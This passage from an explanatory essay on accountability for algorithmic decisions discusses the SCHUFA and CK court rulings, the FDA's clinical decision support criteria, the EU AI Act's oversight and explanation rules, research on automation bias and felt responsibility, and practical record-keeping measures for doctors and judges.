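The Court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court's conclusion depended on the German court's factual finding about banks. The same score might therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows it, but only information when the bank is more independent. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a bank follows the score, because a bank that examined every applicant's debts for itself might refuse mostly the same people.

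A comparison with and without the score would be better evidence. In Dane County, seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges only slightly more likely to agree with it, so it would be hard to argue that the recommendation determined most of their decisions. The argument would be much easier for Cigna's batches of refusals if its doctors really reviewed them as quickly as ProPublica reported. (Both examples are American. In the EU, a separate directive with a similar rule covers criminal justice.)

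The ruling applies less clearly to a hospital that runs a classifier on its own patients. SCHUFA calculated the score and the bank used it, whereas the hospital does both. The ruling would matter more if an outside company analysed the scans and sent the hospital only its flags. If the hospital automatically booked a biopsy for everyone flagged, the flag might count as the company's decision. The company would then also have to meet stricter conditions, because scans are health data.

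### What the explanation has to contain

A second case concerned the content of the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit. An Austrian court suspected that the explanation didn't describe the calculation behind the refusal.

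In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to let her tell which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

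The company can't refuse just because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally let companies refuse such requests to protect trade secrets.

With the kind of explanation CK won, Loomis could have learned whether fewer arrests would have changed his rating, but not whether the rating was right. If CK learned that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she would know why the assessment went against her, but not whether younger customers really fail to pay €10 bills. On Marsili's account, someone who claimed that CK wouldn't pay would owe her an answer to that question as well. The judgment gives her an explanation of the calculation, which she could use to dispute the claim.

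### The American test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Since 2016, however, a statute has exempted some decision support if a professional can check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance isn't binding, and the current version dates from 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

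1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

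The fourth criterion is close to Lackey's view that an expert should have grounds of her own for a diagnosis. If the professional can have such grounds, American law treats the software rather like a textbook. If she can't, the software is a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, though device status doesn't ban it.

The guidance describes a program that fails the fourth criterion. It analyzes a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctor can't determine which parts of the record it used, whether the training cases resembled her patients, or which variables led to these options. The doctor could tell the patient only that the program was trained on many cases, which is roughly what Mary's doctor told her.

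The image classifier fails the first criterion however well the oncologist understands it. The guidance's examples of devices include software that identifies from an image whether a lesion is malignant. Yet the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, if the program draws on accepted sources and a professional reviews the draft. The same program would be a fully regulated device if it analysed the image itself instead of relying on the radiologist's findings.

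So it matters where the sentence came from. The FDA's examples of medical information include both "a BIRADS category 4 lesion is present", which describes a woman's breast, and "twelve CAD annotations are present", which describes what a computer-aided detection (CAD) program displayed. If a radiologist wrote the first mainly because of the second, a doctor who later read the drafted diagnosis could easily think it was based on a human reading of the scan.

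The exemption also depends on what the professional can review, not on whether she reviews it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could read CORA's citations, but its wrong answers still misled some of them. The FDA partly allows for this by not exempting software for urgent decisions, because doctors then have too little time to consider other information and automation bias increases. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency hasn't said which decisions are "time critical". A doctor with two minutes for each routine case may have no more opportunity to review a recommendation than one in an emergency department.

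### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many medical and judicial uses. It places duties on both the provider (usually the maker) and the deployer (the organisation using the system).

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper on the ethics of medical AI, cites research in which informing doctors about automation bias did little to reduce it.

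Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Victor's tumour was found a year after his scan, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted his by then. But the Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which should mean years for a cancer classifier.

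Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a deployer based a decision on a high-risk system's output and the person believes the decision significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may miss. Under Article 86, the person goes to the organisation that used the score, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling she goes to the company that calculated it. She may need to go to both to learn how SCHUFA calculated the score and what the bank did with it.

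However, Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. These include tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, so a European defendant could probably use Article 86 to ask about a score like Loomis's, if a formula as simple as COMPAS counts as AI. Most medical software is instead high-risk because product-safety laws listed in Annex I cover it. A patient therefore couldn't use Article 86 to ask about the classifier's flag, and would have to rely on his doctor's ordinary duty to inform him.

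Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to these systems yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I systems start in August 2028.

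The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the new dates as applying to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 86. That suggests Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

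### Whether human oversight makes bad tools acceptable

All these rules are based on the assumption that a person who can overrule software will catch at least some of its mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of government technology (not the Green of Green and Michel), disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly.

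Green thinks the policies can also make matters worse. An agency can answer objections to a faulty tool by promising that a human will have the final say. The promise makes the tool seem legitimate without fixing it, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the human. Green would instead require the agency to show that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this evidence before the agency used the tool.

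In *Loomis*, for example, if judges can't work out from the five warnings how much to discount a COMPAS score, their involvement has made the score acceptable without making it more accurate.

The evidence doesn't show that human oversight is useless, though. Dane County's judges did better than the PSA's recommendations alone, so some of their disagreements with the tool were probably useful. Green's demand for evidence seems more convincing than a general claim that people can't supervise algorithms, because it would permit oversight where experiments show that it helps.

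### Reasoning with the patient

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* agrees with some of Green's criticism. It objects that regulators often assume adding a human will combine the strengths of people and machines, without saying what the human should do. It proposes that doctors and patients interpret the software's output together, which it calls *co-reasoning*.

The idea comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who listen to one another and give reasons others could accept. Patients usually know less medicine than their doctors, but they can ask questions. If Paul asks his oncologist why she trusts the flag, she has to find a reason or notice that she lacks one. The paper cites research showing that people think more carefully when they know they will have to justify themselves but don't know which reasons others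 will expect.

A patient may also have information the software lacks. Some American programs estimate a person's risk of misusing opioids, and a doctor who trusts this estimate over the patient's account may deny her pain relief she needs. On the co-reasoning view, the doctor should treat the patient's account as evidence about her condition, not just as a preference.

One objection is that this burdens patients with catching the software's errors. In response, the paper distinguishes being answerable from being accountable. A doctor can ask a patient for his reasons, as she might ask a colleague, without making him liable for the result. The patient is protected from blame but still has to make the effort, and a frightened patient who has just heard the word "cancer" may not want to question anyone.

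The paper's evidence is also indirect. It reports that attempts to make users of automated systems more accountable have done little to reduce automation bias, but predicts that patients will be more effective because a conversation exerts a different, more dynamic kind of pressure. That is plausible, and a hospital could test it by comparing consultations with and without patients who had been encouraged to ask questions. Such a test would make co-reasoning compatible with Green's demand for evidence.

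It would help less in a court where, as in *Loomis*, neither the judge nor the lawyers could explain the score.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

Oversight is also supposed to ensure that a person takes responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still feel responsible when software narrows their options. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. For each situation, the screen showed six possible actions, of which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

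In the first nine situations, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash. Participants left with a single option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Only the single-option group avoided more crashes than the rest, so in this experiment the AI improved safety only when it left people no real choice.

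Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But the study measured how responsible people felt, which may be a poor guide to how responsible they were. Even the participants with several options couldn't have prevented the last crash. A hospital could exploit this by letting an oncologist choose between "accept" and "review later" on a screen that gave her no way to assess the flag. She might feel responsible for the result and end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for an error she had no way to catch.

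According to the abstract, the groups didn't differ in how responsible they rated the AI, but the results section reports a significant difference. The participants were volunteers flying a simulated drone, not professionals making decisions about real people. The study is worth repeating with doctors because the FDA is lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

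### Measures for keeping track of a claim

Hospitals and courts can adopt several measures without waiting for regulators. Suppose again that the classifier flags Paul's scan and the oncologist tells him the lesion is malignant, but this time a biopsy finds no cancer.

| Measure | What Paul could find out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed wording | Whether she was reporting the flag or giving her own diagnosis | "According to the software" becomes a habit that nobody notices |
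| Recording one's own view first | What she thought before she saw the flag | She writes something vague enough to fit any result |
| A log of outputs and reasons | What the software displayed and why she accepted it | Staff paste in the same reason every time |
| Named people at the vendor and the hospital | Whom to ask about the software's errors and its threshold | The people named take the blame for things they can't control |
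| Abstention | That nobody had good enough grounds for a diagnosis yet | Nobody follows it up |

Requiring doctors to say when a statement comes from software is the easiest of these rules to adopt, but hospitals that want satisfied patients may have an incentive to let doctors present the software's words as their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment in which people read about a patient consenting to surgery. When the story attributed the conversation to an AI, 59.5% were satisfied with it, compared with more than 93% when it attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

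Recording a view before seeing the algorithm's output takes more time and works only if the doctor can form one. It doesn't always improve accuracy, but the record may help her if a patient sues.

Koliou and colleagues recommend recording in the log the software's estimate, its limits, the alternatives discussed and the reason for the decision. They also recommend recording the version of any language model, because an update can change its performance. Otherwise, if a patient complained two years later, it might be impossible to reproduce what his doctor had read.

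Naming people works best if each answers only for what they know. Someone at the vendor can explain what a flag means and which cancers the classifier tends to miss. Someone at the hospital can explain why it bought the classifier, how it set the threshold and how often flags are correct there. Neither should have to defend the oncologist's statement that the lesion is malignant. Limiting their responsibility this way avoids the unfairness that Sparrow and Flenady warn about.

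Abstention is useful only if it leads to another course of action. The drone participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them all couldn't save the drone. An oncologist has a better alternative, because she can withhold the diagnosis and order a biopsy. A judge has to pass some sentence, but he can decline to make a finding about risk and rely on other grounds. Jülich's "Undetermined" would help most where the institution has already decided what happens next.

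If a hospital could adopt only two of these measures, attributed wording and a log would be a sensible choice. The patient would learn immediately from the wording what his doctor is claiming, and someone else could use the log to check whether she described her reasons truthfully.

### Two statements rewritten

A radiology report might contain this line:

> Malignant nodule, right upper lobe (AI-assisted reading).

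A surgeon reading it can't tell whether the radiologist saw signs of cancer or accepted a flag. She could write this instead:

> The classifier (version 4.2) flagged a nodule in the right upper lobe. About 32 in 100 patients it flags at this hospital have cancer. Before opening its result, I recorded a 12 mm nodule with an irregular border. I consider the nodule suspicious and recommend a biopsy, but I am not diagnosing cancer. Dr L. Marsh, the imaging safety lead, can answer questions about the classifier. Signed, Dr R. Osei

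Dr Osei relays the classifier's flag, but the description, the suspicion and the recommendation are her own. Dr Marsh can answer for the figure of 32 in 100, which describes the classifier's record at the hospital, not this patient's chance of cancer. That chance may be higher because Dr Osei also found the nodule suspicious.

The second example is a New York judge who borrows the Loomis judge's phrase:

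> Your record and the risk assessment suggest that you're extremely high risk to re-offend.

He could say this instead:

> The probation department's report gives you a COMPAS rank of 8 out of 10 for reoffending. In a study of people who began probation outside New York City in 2009, police rearrested about 43 in 100 of those with that rank within two years. I treat that as limited evidence about you. My own finding is that you will probably reoffend on probation, because you committed two burglaries during your last term and stopped going to treatment. I refuse probation for that reason and because of the harm you did to the people you robbed.

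The defendant can now ask the department about his rank and dispute whether the study applies to him. He can also appeal against the finding if he did go to treatment. The rewritten remark doesn't prove that the score had only a limited influence, since the judge might have taken the burglaries less seriously if the rank had been 3. But the judge no longer says "extremely", which neither the rank nor his own finding supports.
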